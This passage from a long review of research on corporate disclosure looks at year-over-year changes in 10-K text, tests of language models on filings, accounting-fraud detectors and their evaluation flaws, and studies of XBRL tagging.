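The main example in *Lazy Prices* is Baxter International, a medical products company whose 10-Ks had long changed little from year to year. But in the 10-K it filed on February 23, 2010, mentions of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rose from 28 to 48, and mentions of the Colleague pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein, rose from 28 to 79. Baxter also changed its warning about the pump from possible "additional charges" to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments".

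Baxter also removed a reference to resuming US sales of new pumps. The earlier 10-K said a 2006 agreement with the government set out the steps Baxter had to take to resume those sales. The new filing mentioned the agreement but omitted that description.

Baxter's share price did not react. Two months later, *The New York Times* reported that the FDA was tightening its rules on infusion pumps, and in early May it reported that Baxter was recalling its Colleague pumps from the US market. The shares lost more than 20 percent in about two weeks.

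Cohen and colleagues chose this case knowing how it ended, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't test it. It also shows how hard it is to separate new information from old. Baxter had stopped shipping new pumps in the United States in 2005 and had had several serious recalls since. Anyone who followed the company already knew the pump was in trouble. The edits added a hint that the trouble was about to become much more expensive.

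### Why prices moved late

Across the whole sample, Cohen and colleagues found no detectable price reaction around the filing date. The gap between changers and non-changers opened over the following six months and did not close. This pattern is unusual because when investors underreact to news, prices normally move at once and then drift further in the same direction.

The researchers' explanation is that hardly anyone compared the two texts. A 10-K shows last year's financial figures next to this year's, but it doesn't show last year's wording. To test this explanation, they used the SEC's logs of who downloaded each filing to find investors who had fetched both the current report and the previous year's. Among companies that had changed their text, those with such readers saw their shares fall 0.19 percent within three days. Shares of the companies without such readers barely moved at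 first and were down 0.27 percent after thirty days.

A second test supports the same conclusion. About a third of the reports contained explicit comparisons, such as a statement that sales had fallen from the prior year. Among these reports, the gap in monthly returns between changers and non-changers was 9 basis points, which is indistinguishable from zero, compared with 53 basis points among the rest.

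Neither test is an experiment, and companies that attract careful readers or spell out their comparisons probably differ from others in many ways. But inattention explains both results and the lack of a reaction on the filing date, and it is hard to think of an equally simple explanation for all three.

### Earnings, bad news and bankruptcies

A fall in the share price shows that investors were disappointed but not why, so Cohen and colleagues also looked at what happened inside the companies. Two quarters after a heavily edited report, operating income, net income and sales were lower relative to the company's assets. This result was clear on three of the four similarity measures and weak on the fourth, cosine similarity. Heavy editing also tended to come before disappointing earnings and more 8-Ks.

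The link with bankruptcy is much weaker. Only two of the four measures predicted a bankruptcy within the following year, with t-statistics of 2.00 and 2.19, and the models accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation in which companies went bankrupt. This is far too weak to serve as a warning system, though a reader may expect one from the abstract's mention of "even future firm-level bankruptcies".

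By the researchers' word counts, 86 percent of the changes were negative in tone, though a company could just as well rewrite its 10-K to describe a successful new product. The researchers suggest that fear of lawsuits is part of the reason, since shareholders sue more often over omitted bad news than over good news. The 14 percent of changes that were positive came before higher returns.

### How well the finding holds up

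Researchers have tried hundreds of ways to predict share prices, and some will work by luck in any set of past data. Yılkı (2026), in *Supply Chain Propagation of Textual Signals*, cites a well-known proposal by Harvey, Liu and Zhu that a new predictor should need a t-statistic of at least 3, not 2. The 188-point result falls below that threshold. For whole reports, all four measures meet it in the equal-weighted tests, and Jaccard and the simple measure also meet it in the value-weighted ones. Yılkı's own predictor, which combines a language model's reading of 255 large companies' MD&As with data on their suppliers and customers, has a t-statistic of only 2.64.

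Editing could also simply reflect a large, well-known event, such as a merger. When Cohen and colleagues removed companies with mergers, bankruptcies, strategic alliances and similar events, the value-weighted gap after the five adjustments fell from 34–51 basis points to 29–38. They describe the result as robust, which seems a little generous because two of the four measures fell below conventional significance.

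The effect reported in *Lazy Prices* may have weakened since. Researchers who followed 97 published predictors of returns found that the average one earned 26 percent less after the period covered by the original data, and 58 percent less after publication, when other investors could copy it. *Lazy Prices* uses data up to 2014 and has become well known among professional investors. If its effect shrank by the average post-publication amount, 34 to 58 basis points would now be 14 to 24.

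Trading costs would reduce the returns further. Changers were somewhat larger than non-changers, with an average market value of $3.5 billion compared with $2.5 billion, and their shares cost no more to borrow. Cohen and colleagues therefore doubt that costs explain the result, but they did not calculate returns after costs. An investor who replaced the whole portfolio every three months would have roughly 100 to 175 basis points each time to cover trading costs on both sides.

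Neither the decay in returns nor trading costs matter much to a regulator, because SEC staff don't trade on what they find. If returns have shrunk because hedge funds now compare filings by computer, the edits may be as informative as ever, and investors may just be reacting sooner. A regulator needs to know whether edits predict trouble that isn't already visible.

The evidence is mixed on whether these changes tell readers anything they couldn't already have known. Share prices kept falling for six months after the filing, which they would have had no reason to do if the market had already fully absorbed the bad news. The share-price tests also control for recent returns and the latest earnings surprise. The tests of later income and sales are weaker because they compare each company with its own average over time but don't control for how it was doing when it filed. A company whose sales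 have just dropped will rewrite its MD&A to explain the drop, and its sales will probably still be low two quarters later. In that case the accounts would have given the same warning.

### What text adds to the numbers

The natural check is whether a program predicts better from the accounts and the text together than from the accounts alone. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) did this in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, using the MD&As of 45,964 quarterly reports filed between 2001 and 2024. They tested how well a program could rank companies by their share returns on the first trading day when investors could react. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the real one exactly and 0 if the two are unrelated.

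A conventional statistical model trained on past returns scored 0.0714 using accounting figures and analysts' forecasts, and 0.0735 with the MD&A added. In this test, the narrative added almost nothing to the numbers.

Language models did better in one respect. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 0.1009 on the same material without any training on returns. But this doesn't show that the narrative helped. Wang and colleagues ran 13 language models on different combinations of inputs over the full period. When the models were given only how each company's accounting figures ranked against those of other companies, their average score was 0.055. Adding the MD&A raised it to 0.057. Nine models improved with the text and four got worse, apparently because it distracted them. Even the largest of these models are much weaker than today's best, which might extract more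 from the same text.

These tests mostly cover the first two days after a filing, when Cohen and colleagues found no reaction to editing, so they can't show whether changes predict returns months later. They do slightly support looking at changes, because a simple count of positive minus negative words scored 0.019, while the change in that count since the company's previous quarterly report scored 0.026.

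To test whether Qwen3-32B was relying on memory of what happened to the companies, Wang and colleagues also removed names, dates and years from the filings. Its first-day score fell only slightly, from 0.076 to 0.072, but its next-day score fell by more than a quarter. Memory therefore explains little of the first-day result but may explain some of the next-day result.

Predicting earnings was no easier. When forecasting the next quarter's earnings directly, the strongest models beat the median analyst only 40 to 43 percent of the time, even when given the MD&A, the accounting ranks and the analysts' average forecast.

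Predicting bankruptcy may be a better use of the text, because a company in danger has to discuss its debts and cash in some detail. *Bankruptcy Prediction from 10-K Narratives* (2026) cites earlier work in which deep learning on companies' disclosures improved predictions. The paper itself uses text scores that a person can inspect, and judges them by what they add to accounting data. That is the right standard, which *Lazy Prices* did not apply to bankruptcies.

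### Asking a language model what changed

Similarity scores measure how much a company rewrote its filing, but a reviewer is more interested in what the changes mean. A language model can at least distinguish "may experience" from "have experienced" and recognize that "sales growth" and "revenue increase" have similar meanings.

In *From Text to Alpha*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) used this ability to look for things companies stop talking about. They built on a 2024 study by Cohen and Nguyen, two of the three *Lazy Prices* researchers, who had found that managers tend to drop a performance measure once it stops looking good. For example, a company might emphasize sales growth for years, then talk about cost savings instead when growth stalls.

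The material was the transcripts of quarterly calls with investors, which are less formal than 10-Ks, from companies in the S&P 100 index between 2010 and 2024. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro listed every performance measure mentioned in each call. A second model turned each phrase into a string of numbers, so that a program could calculate how close two phrases are in meaning. For each measure mentioned a year earlier, the program then looked for the closest match in the current call. A similarity of 0.6 or more counted as fully kept (1), 0.4 or less counted as dropped (0), and values in between received partial credit. The company's score is

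score = 1 − (sum of the credits / number of measures mentioned a year earlier)

If a company mentioned four measures last year, and this year two have clear matches, one has a match of 0.5 and one has none, the credits are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. The score is 1 − 2.5/4, or 0.375, meaning the company has dropped a little over a third of what it used to emphasize.

The companies that dropped the most measures later earned 0.52 percentage points a month less than those that dropped the fewest, with a t-statistic of −2.55. The older method, which looks for names and figures and matches them word for word, found a gap of only 0.14 points in the same data, which could easily be chance. It did worse because its most common "dropped measures" were fragments such as "the %" and "a % increase", while the language model's were market share, share repurchases and revenue growth.

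This result calls for caution. Choi and colleagues found that, with standard controls, the score did not significantly predict the returns of individual companies (t = −0.95). They also chose the cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.6 partly because those values predicted well, so the reported performance is better than it would be on new data. The older method's failure on these hundred companies is another reason for caution. Cohen and Nguyen had found their effect in a much broader set of companies, and it may be weaker among the largest ones, which analysts watch most closely.

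The more lasting contribution is probably the list itself, because it gives a reviewer something specific to ask about, which a similarity score of 0.83 does not. For example, the reviewer can ask a company why it discussed market share in every call last year and has not mentioned it since. The reviewer can also check the claim against the transcripts in a few minutes, which matters because the model may have missed a mention.

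### A reason to look, and no more than that

Year-over-year changes to a company's filings predict trouble only on average. In *Lazy Prices*, Jaccard similarity by itself accounted for about 0.17 percent of the differences in monthly returns between companies. A relationship that weak is nearly useless for judging one company, though it is enough to matter to an investor who holds a thousand stocks.

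Comparing filings year over year is more promising as a way to choose what to read than as a way to predict outcomes. The SEC's Disclosure Review Program covers 7,400 companies, and the fifth with the most heavily edited filings would be about 1,480 companies, or roughly five for each member of its staff. A program that also marks the altered sentences could save reviewers most of the reading by letting them skip unchanged passages, even if the similarity score predicted nothing.

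Most changes found by comparing a company's filings from year to year would be innocent. Companies rewrite their filings because they bought a competitor, an accounting rule changed, or someone new is writing them. Cohen and colleagues found that Jaccard similarity was 0.06 lower when a company used in-house lawyers, about a third of the typical variation between reports.

There is also a more basic problem with treating a changed filing as suspicious. Baxter changed its 10-K to tell investors, cautiously, that things had got worse, as the rules require. A company determined to hide the same problem would have left last year's wording alone and been counted among the non-changers. After finding the flaw in Google+, Alphabet stated that its risk factors had not materially changed, and a search for changes would miss that kind of filing.

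## Studies that test fraud detectors against known cases

To find companies that falsify their accounts without changing their wording, researchers collect filings from companies that the SEC charged over their accounts or that later had to correct them. They then train a program to distinguish these filings from those of other companies.

In a typical test, researchers label a 10-K as misreported if a later SEC case or correction covers the year it reports on. They train a classifier on filings from, say, 1991 to 2001, then have it score filings from a later year, such as 2003, without the labels. They count how many of the highest-scoring companies had misreported. They test on later years because a regulator needs a program that works on filings whose outcome nobody knows yet.

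Most labels come from the SEC's Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Releases, which are notices about cases over false accounts or poor audits. Others come from restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published.

### The F-score

Dechow, Ge and colleagues introduced the standard detector based on financial figures in *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements* (2011). They went through 2,190 enforcement releases from 1982 to 2005 and identified 676 companies that had misstated their accounts. In the years of the misstatements, these companies had unusually high accruals (profits recorded before the cash arrives, such as profit from a sale on credit). More of their assets were "soft" (neither cash nor property and equipment), which gives managers more room to choose a flattering value. The companies were also raising money from investors, and their shares had done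 well in the preceding years.

The researchers expected companies to inflate revenue with fictitious credit sales, and were surprised to find that cash sales were rising too. Many of the companies were growing, and some had pushed real goods onto customers at the end of a quarter or sold goods with a right of return that should have ruled out counting them as sales.

Dechow and colleagues combined such measures in a logistic regression and divided the resulting probability by the average:

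F-score = (estimated probability of misstatement) / (share of all company-years with a misstatement)

A company with an F-score of 1 has an average risk of misreporting. If 1 percent of companies misreport, a company that scores 1.4 has a risk of 1.4 percent. Over half of the misstating companies scored 1.4 or more, compared with 20 percent of all public companies. An investigator who examined every company scoring 1.4 or more would therefore have to look at a fifth of the market and would still miss almost half of the misstating companies.

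### Why most flags are false

Suppose that 50 of 5,000 companies are misreporting, a base rate of 1 percent. A detector catches 70 percent of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of the honest companies. It finds 35 of the 50. But 10 percent of 4,950 honest companies is 495, so the detector flags 530 companies in all, and its precision is 35/530, or 6.6 percent. In general,

precision = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

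where b is the base rate, c is the share of misreporting companies that the detector catches, and f is the share of honest companies that it flags. Because honest companies are so numerous, f matters most. For half of its flags to be right, this detector would have to cut its false alarms from 10 percent of honest companies to 0.7 percent without missing any more of the guilty ones.

Accuracy, the share of all companies classified correctly, is a poor measure here. The detector classifies 4,490 of the 5,000 companies correctly, or about 90 percent. A program that labeled every company honest would be 99 percent accurate but would detect no fraud.

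A list can help a regulator decide whom to examine even if 93 percent of the companies on it are flagged wrongly. If SEC staff picked 530 companies at random, they would expect to find about five that were misreporting. This list of 530 contains 35, and only 15 more are among the 4,470 companies left off it. The staff already complete over 3,000 reviews of annual reports a year, so reading 530 more closely would change their priorities more than it would add to their workload.

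Whether a one-in-fifteen chance of fraud is enough to act on depends on what happens to the flagged company. A careful reading of its filings does an honest company no harm, and a comment letter takes up some of its time and adds legal fees. A public accusation could ruin it, so nobody should make one on those odds.

### A stronger model and a flaw in its test

*Introducing Machine Learning to Corporate Fraud Detection* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020), by Yang Bao, Bin Ke and colleagues, described a detector that seemed much better than older models. It used 28 figures taken directly from financial statements, such as inventories and total debt, instead of ratios chosen by experts. Its method, RUSBoost, builds many small decision trees in sequence, each time giving more weight to the cases that earlier trees got wrong. It trains each tree on the fraud cases and only a random sample of the honest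 companies, which would otherwise far outnumber them.

The researchers tested it on 2003 to 2008 with two measures. The first, AUC, is the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen fraud case a higher score than a randomly chosen other company. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The second considers only the 1 percent of companies with the highest scores. Each fraud case among them adds

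1 / log₂(rank + 1)

to the total, so a case ranked first adds 1, a case ranked third adds 0.5 and a case ranked seventh adds 0.33. Dividing by the highest possible total gives a ranking score from 0 to 1. It suits regulators better than AUC does, because they can investigate only the top of the list.

Many frauds last several years, which complicates these tests. If the training data label a company as fraudulent in 2001, and the same fraud is still going on in 2003, the program may simply recognize the company. This is a form of data leakage, in which the training data include information that would not be available in real use. To address this, Bao and colleagues changed a fraud's training labels to "honest" when it spanned both the training and test periods.

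In *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning* (2021), Walker, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, reran the published code and found that this step had missed some cases. Of the 413 fraud cases in the data, 17 had two identification numbers, because the company lacked some figure for a year in the middle and the researchers had treated the years on either side as separate frauds. The auto parts maker Delphi, for example, misstated its accounts from 2000 to 2004. Because its earlier and later years had different numbers, the program treated them as separate frauds, left the earlier years labelled as fraudulent, and then "detected" Delphi in the later years.

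Those 17 cases supplied 10 of the model's 16 correct hits. When Walker restored the original numbers, the hits fell to 9 and precision fell from 4.5 percent to 2.5 percent, slightly below the 2.63 percent reported for the older model. The base rate in the data was about 0.7 percent, so both models still did several times better than chance.

Bao, Ke and colleagues, in *A Response to “Critique of an Article on Machine Learning”* (2021), defended their results, but in 2022 they published a correction. Gow (2022), in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?*, set the new figures beside the old ones:

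| Test on 2003–2008 | AUC | Ranking score, top 1% | Hits in top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, as published | 0.725 | 0.049 | 16 |
| Older model, as published | 0.672 | 0.028 | 9 |
| New model, corrected | 0.723 | 0.024 | 10 |
| Older model, corrected (AUC and ranking score worked out from Gow's percentages) | 0.671 | 0.027 | 8 |

The new model had led the older one by 75 percent on the ranking score, but after the correction it trailed by 13 percent. It still found two more cases but ranked its cases lower. The AUC hardly changed because it averages over thousands of companies, so a few cases at the top barely affect it. A reader who looked only at AUC would have missed that the model had lost most of its practical advantage.

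The correction also noted that the new model still had the best ranking score in 2003 to 2005. Gow objects that the original paper's test period was 2003 to 2008, and that readers need to know nobody chose the period for its results. There are few cases in any period. By Walker's count, even the uncorrected model made 12 of its 16 hits in the first two years and none in 2008.

The two sides still disagree about what went wrong. According to the correction, the cause was an error in the program code. Walker (2022), in *Erroneous Erratum to Accounting Fraud Article*, maintains that the fault was in the dataset and remains unexplained. The journal investigated his complaint and closed the case after reviewers found that misconduct had not been definitively established. Klein (2023), who edits the journal that published Walker's criticism, objects in *Journal of Accounting Research’s Report on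 Its Own Research-Misconduct Investigation* that the inquiry never examined how the error arose.

Fixing the identification numbers does not remove all the leakage. In an earlier draft, Bao and colleagues put the average gap between a fraud and its enforcement release at five years, but their published test leaves only two years between training and testing. A model scoring 2003 filings may therefore have trained on 2001 labels that the SEC did not supply until 2006. A regulator in 2003 would have had fewer known cases to learn from, and would probably have done worse.

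Better data may improve detection more than a better algorithm. In *Using machine learning to detect misstatements*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues found that accounting figures alone do not detect misstatements well, and that adding information on share prices, auditors and corporate governance improves the results. *Predicting material misstatements using machine learning* (2025) tries to predict misstatements before they happen. Its most useful predictors include whether a company is foreign and how much it has set aside for interest and penalties on uncertain tax positions.

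### From numbers to words

Companies that manipulate their figures often try to make the numbers look ordinary, so researchers have also searched the surrounding text for signs of fraud. Hoberg and Lewis (2017), in *Do Fraudulent Firms Produce Abnormal Disclosure?*, applied a topic model to MD&A sections. They compared companies facing SEC accounting cases with others of similar industry, size and age, and with the same companies in years when they reported honestly. The misreporting companies wrote more than expected about strong revenue and research spending but gave fewer figures to explain their results. They wrote less about cash shortages, and their managers mentioned themselves less often.

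Purda and Skillicorn (2015), in *Accounting Variables, Deception, and a Bag of Words*, used a program to select the words that indicate misreporting. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier which finds the boundary that best separates two groups, on the words in annual and quarterly reports. The resulting word list detected misreporting better than ready-made lists or models based on financial figures. Truthful reports sometimes contained more negative and supposedly deceptive language than false ones, perhaps because honest managers admit problems that dishonest ones leave out.

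The most detailed test is Brown, Crowley and Elliott's *What Are You Saying?* (2020). It used 131,528 10-Ks filed between 1994 and 2012, which contained more than 3 billion words according to Gies Business' *Topic analysis a strong predictor of financial misreporting* (2019). For each five-year period, a topic model sorted the words into 31 topics. The researchers then measured what proportion of each 10-K from the following year concerned each topic, and adjusted the proportions for industry.

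The researchers trained a logistic regression on the five-year period and used it to score the following year's filings from these shares. They compared the shares' predictive power with that of an expanded version of the F-score and of 20 measures of style, including length, readability and tone. They tested every model on three sets of known cases: enforcement releases, restatements that appeared intentional, and amended 10-Ks that mentioned fraud, irregularities or an investigation.

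On the enforcement cases, topics alone had an AUC of 0.680, compared with 0.708 for the expanded F-score and 0.649 for style. All three together reached 0.752. Misreporting companies tended to write more about rising income, mergers and share issues, and less about loans, cost commitments and environmental risks. But these patterns were not stable. The topic of rising income was a significant predictor in ten of the twelve test years, though in four of those ten it predicted honest reporting.

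### The 59 percent gain

The paper's best-known figure is that topics improved detection "by as much as 59%". When only the 5 percent of filings with the highest scores were flagged, a model using both the financial figures and the style measures caught 14.11 percent of the misreported filings. Adding topics raised this to 22.44 percent, a relative increase of 59 percent. The absolute gain was about 8 percentage points, or 26 more filings over twelve years.

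| Known cases | Base rate in test years | Caught in top 5% without topics | Caught in top 5% with topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement releases | 1.41% | 14.1% (70 filings) | 22.4% (96 filings) |
| Intentional restatements | 1.18% | 6.4% (17) | 9.7% (24) |
| Amended 10-Ks | 1.89% | 15.9% (98) | 16.8% (105) |
| Enforcement releases, without repeat offenders | 0.45% | 12.8% (26) | 12.0% (24) |

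A random 5 percent of filings would include about 5 percent of the cases. On enforcement cases, the full model flags about 1,490 filings, of which 96, or about 6.4 percent, are misreported. That precision is close to the figure in the worked example, but this list contains less than a quarter of the cases, compared with 70 percent in the example. When the model flags the top tenth of filings, it catches 33 percent of the cases.

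The last row of the table considerably weakens the main claim. To check whether the program was just recognizing companies, Brown and colleagues removed those labelled as misreporting in the training years. This took out about two-thirds of the enforcement cases, and the gain disappeared. Topics still helped in the top 10 percent, where the full model caught 44 filings instead of 40, but with so few cases either difference could be due to chance.

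Brown and colleagues say the removed cases came from repeat offenders with unrelated episodes of misreporting, but that is hard to reconcile with their numbers. The removal left 134 filings from 133 companies, as would happen if most of the removed filings were later years of the same fraud. In that case, the 59 percent partly measures how well the program recognizes companies it was trained on, as with Delphi.

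For the enforcement test, the researchers also assumed that every case was public by the end of the training period, because the database did not give release dates. For restatements and amended 10-Ks, they had dates and used only cases that were public at the time. These tests are more realistic, and the gains were smaller. On restatements, the full model flagged roughly 990 filings, of which 24 were actual cases, a precision of 2.4 percent, about twice the base rate.

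The paper's main example is Enron, the energy company that collapsed in late 2001. The model ranked its 1999 filing at the 93rd percentile for risk and its 2000 filing at the 98.5th, with about 150 companies ranked as riskier in the first year and about 30 in the second. Enron's size and the amount of text about rising income contributed most to the 1999 score. But the SEC's cases covered Enron's accounts from 1997 onward, and the model that scored the 1999 filing was trained on filings from 1994 to 1998. Unless Enron's 1998 filing was missing from the data, the training data already labelled Enron a fraud, using information that didn't become public until about three years later.

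The explanation for the scores also changes from one year to the next. Enron wrote more about rising income than 98 percent of its industry in 1999 and less than nearly all of its industry in 2000, when that topic contributed most to its high score. Brown and colleagues suggest that executives were drawing attention away from their manipulated earnings, which is possible. But the explanation is of little use to an investigator if both a lot of text on a topic and very little can count as suspicious.

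### Language models and frauds they may already know

Other researchers have struggled to check these results because much of the data is private. Amin and Aßenmacher (2025), in *Do Companies Reveal Their Own Fraud?*, released an open dataset of 89,453 filings, 2.9 percent of them labelled fraudulent. They trained classifiers on filings up to 2008 and tested them on filings from 2011, leaving a gap because the SEC takes years to bring a case.

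The classifiers that used only the MD&A text did badly, whether they worked from topics or from two small language models that turn passages into lists of numbers. In several versions, accuracy was 97 percent, but average precision and recall (the share caught) were 0.49 and 0.50. A program that called every filing honest would score the same. The classifier with 29 topics had an AUC of 0.68, the same as Brown and colleagues' topics, so it could rank filings somewhat better than chance, but its scores almost never reached the threshold for calling a filing fraudulent. A regulator who only wanted a starting list could still have used the ranking.

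The best-performing classifier used what Amin and Aßenmacher call tabular data, which seems to mean details from the filing itself, such as industry and location, rather than accounting figures. By a rough calculation from their reported averages, it caught just over a quarter of the fraudulent filings, and about 60 percent of its flags were right. These results are suspiciously good, and the choice of companies may partly explain them. Amin and Aßenmacher took most companies from a list the SEC published in 2025, which would omit many that had disappeared by then. The list lacked 342 of the 534 companies with fraud labels, which they added separately. The classifier may therefore have learned partly to recognize the kinds of companies that no longer exist.

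These text models are tiny compared with the leading systems of late 2026, so their failure is weak evidence of what a current system could do. A modern language model can read a whole 10-K and notice that the explanation for rising sales doesn't fit the cash flow statement. But its training text covered Enron's collapse, so a correct verdict on the company's 1999 filing may come only from memory. Memory could also lead it to clear a company just because the company has a good reputation.

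Removing names and dates, as Wang and colleagues did, helps only partly, because a model can recognize famous frauds much more easily than ordinary quarterly results. Few companies other than Enron combined gas pipelines, a huge energy trading business and a Houston headquarters in the 1990s. Comparing the model's results on famous and obscure frauds would give some idea of how much it relies on memory.

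The cleanest test would use only filings written after the model's training ended. But Amin and Aßenmacher found that frauds went undetected for an average of 6.5 years. For a model trained on text up to 2026, most of the fraud labels needed for this test will not exist until the 2030s, when the model will no longer be in use. Researchers could instead train a model only on text from before the test year, but it would have less to learn from.

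### What the labels leave out

All these tests count a company as honest if nobody caught it. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many frauds this misses by studying the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look hard for old problems. The paper compares how much fraud came to light at these companies and at others. It estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times, and that about 10 percent of large public companies commit securities fraud in a given year. Securities fraud includes more than false accounts, so the 10 percent figure isn't directly comparable with the base rates above.

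Undetected fraud changes the worked example a great deal. Suppose the 50 known cases are a third of the total, so another 100 companies are misreporting undetected. If the detector catches 70 percent of these too, 70 of its 495 "false" alarms are correct, and its precision is 105/530, or 20 percent. But if the undetected companies look just like honest ones, it flags only 10 of them. Its precision is then 8.5 percent, and it catches 45 of the 150 misreporting companies, or 30 percent instead of 70. The published tests can't show which possibility is right.

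The less favourable interpretation is quite plausible, because the companies that get caught are not a random sample. Dechow and colleagues acknowledge that their model predicts whether a company both misstated its accounts and faced an SEC case over it. The largest tenth of companies made up 14.7 percent of their misstating group, and the smallest tenth only 5.1 percent. Large companies may cheat more, but they also get more attention from journalists, analysts and SEC staff, and a classifier can't tell these explanations apart. Size was one of the two main reasons for Enron's high score in 1999. Dechow and colleagues reply that many cases begin with a whistleblower, a press report or the company's own correction, so the SEC's choices are unlikely to explain all of their results.

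The records of known cases also contain errors and gaps. *Proxies and Databases in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff and colleagues, 2017) compared four widely used databases with 1,243 detailed case histories and found that a study's results can depend on which database it uses. Enforcement releases did best at identifying serious misconduct, according to Brown and colleagues, but the releases miss cases the SEC lacks the resources to pursue.

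Even Enron is labeled differently depending on who prepared the data. Dechow and colleagues count 24 enforcement releases connected with Enron, more than for any other company. Gow found only one in Bao and colleagues' data, and it concerned Citigroup's role in Enron's financing. Amin and Aßenmacher count a case only if the SEC named the company as a respondent, which excludes frauds where the SEC pursued only the executives.

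Studies can instead search amended filings, which finds cases that the SEC never pursued but introduces other errors. Brown and colleagues read 50 of the amended 10-Ks that their search had flagged, and 44 fitted their definition of an irregularity. They also read 20 unflagged ones and found one irregularity. They concluded that missed cases were not a major concern, but a sample of 20 is too small to settle that. If there were many thousands of unflagged amendments and even 5 percent contained irregularities, the search could have missed as many cases as it found.

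Labels from different sources can also show opposite trends over the same period. In Brown and colleagues' data, the share of 10-Ks covered by an enforcement release fell from 2.5 percent in 2000 to 0.4 percent in 2010, while the share with a suspicious amendment rose from 1.0 to 2.0 percent. Bao and colleagues ended their test period in 2008 because they believed the SEC had begun to pursue less accounting fraud. A program trained only on enforcement releases from the following years would treat misreporting as having become rare. SEC enforcement has fallen recently, so enforcement labels for the 2020s may be even sparser.

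## Studies of machine-readable tagging

Fraud detectors such as the F-score need the same figures from thousands of companies. For years, researchers mostly bought them from commercial databases, which copied the numbers from filings and fitted them into their own categories. In 2009 the SEC began requiring companies to label the figures in their financial statements themselves, using XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language). XBRL US (2026), a nonprofit that promotes the format, describes it as a free, open standard that works with several file types.

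### One figure and its tag

*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) gives an example from a Bank of America quarterly report: "Net change in derivatives (1,496) 636 (2,874) 3,145". A person can tell from the column headings that the last number covers the first nine months of 2025, and from a note on the page that the amounts are in millions. A PDF mainly stores characters and their positions, so a program has to work out both facts from the layout.

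In XBRL, the company attaches this information to the number:

| Part | For this figure |
|---|---|
| Value | 3,145, with a scale of one million |
| Tag | the dictionary's name for this kind of change in derivatives |
| Period | January 1 to September 30, 2025 |
| Unit | US dollars |
| Company | Bank of America, by its SEC identification number |

Tagging lets a program collect the same item for every bank that reports it, without having to find a page or read a table. The program can also check the arithmetic. *FinVerBench* (2026), a test of whether language models can verify financial statements, takes its figures from the SEC's free database of tagged data and confirms that each company's assets equal its liabilities plus equity.

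These comparisons depend on a shared dictionary of tags, called a taxonomy. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *FinTagging*, count 17,688 concepts in the taxonomy for US accounting rules. The 142 recent 10-Ks they collected contain 261,457 tagged numbers, or about 1,840 each, but use only 3,953 of the concepts.

A company that finds no suitable tag can create its own. Some of these custom tags are necessary, because some companies have unusual assets or sources of income. But a program can't match a custom tag with anything in other companies' filings, so it can't compare the number the tag labels. Wang, Qian and colleagues describe an attempt to match custom tags from 2009 to 2022 with standard ones. The attempt covered nearly 200,000 custom tags, more than ten times the number of concepts in the standard dictionary. It produced plausible matches for a substantial share of them, which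 suggests that companies often created tags they didn't need.

At first, companies filed a readable document and a separate tagged copy, and the two could be inconsistent. In 2018 the SEC adopted Inline XBRL, which puts the tags inside the readable document. The largest companies had to switch in 2019 and the smallest by 2021.

### Why the phase-in works as an experiment

The SEC introduced tagging by company size, largest first. The roughly 500 companies with more than $5 billion of publicly held shares began in mid-2009, other large companies in 2010, and the rest in 2011. In its first year, each company tagged the numbers in its main financial statements but tagged each footnote only as a block of text. It began tagging the numbers inside the footnotes a year later.

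If companies had chosen when to start, the most open ones might have gone first, and researchers could have mistaken their openness for an effect of tagging. Because the SEC set the dates, researchers can compare companies that had just started with companies that had not:

effect = (change at companies that started tagging) − (change at companies that had not)

Suppose researchers want to know whether tagging made shares cheaper to trade. One measure is the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which an investor can buy and sell a share at the same moment. If the spread rises from 0.10 to 0.13 percent of the share price at tagging companies, and from 0.20 to 0.21 percent at the others, the estimated effect of tagging is the first increase minus the second, or a rise of 0.02 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed spreads equally in both groups.

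The design's main weakness is that it doesn't separate the effect of tagging from anything else that affected large companies differently. The first group started tagging in 2009, when markets were recovering from the financial crisis, and the companies available for comparison were all smaller.

### Trading costs, disclosure and small investors

The SEC expected tagging to help small investors catch up with large ones. An early study, from 2014, found signs of the opposite. It compared tagging companies with matched companies in the same industry, looking at trading around their 10-K filings before and after the rule and allowing for each company's normal level of trading. Bid-ask spreads widened at the tagging companies, and their shares became harder to trade without moving the price. Trading volume fell, especially in small trades.

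Dealers widen spreads when they fear that the other trader knows more than they do. The researchers therefore suggested that large investors, who could afford the software and staff to use the tags, had gained an advantage. The results held when the researchers excluded financial companies and 10-Ks filed in late 2008, so the financial crisis is not an obvious explanation. The effects seemed to shrink somewhat in later years.

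Some early evidence was favourable. Other researchers studied 1,536 annual and quarterly reports from 428 companies in the first wave and found that share prices became less volatile and information gaps between investors narrowed.

Tagging also changed what companies disclosed. Blankespoor (2012; final version published in a journal in 2019), in *The Impact of Investor Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice*, studied the later move from block tags to detailed footnote tags. The rule changed how companies had to label their footnotes but not what the footnotes had to contain. Companies that had made the move still put more numbers in their footnotes than similar companies that had not. The increase was often larger where detailed information mattered more to investors, and smaller at companies that already received much attention. Companies probably added the numbers because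 they expected more people to look at their footnotes, although they may also have chosen numbers that were convenient to disclose.

Later studies mostly report benefits from tagging. The SEC staff's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2026) cites several that link tagging to more accurate forecasts by financial analysts, and one that found the opposite. It also cites Kim, Li and Liu (2019), who found that tagging reduced the disadvantage of individual investors and foreign institutions relative to domestic institutions.

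Early and late findings probably differ for several reasons. In the first year, the tags covered the main statements of the most closely watched companies, whose figures investors could already get from databases. Tags for detailed footnotes and smaller companies, where a program saves more work, came later. Good software was also scarce at first. In a survey published in 2012, only two of 26 analysts and investors (8 percent) used tagged data in their work.

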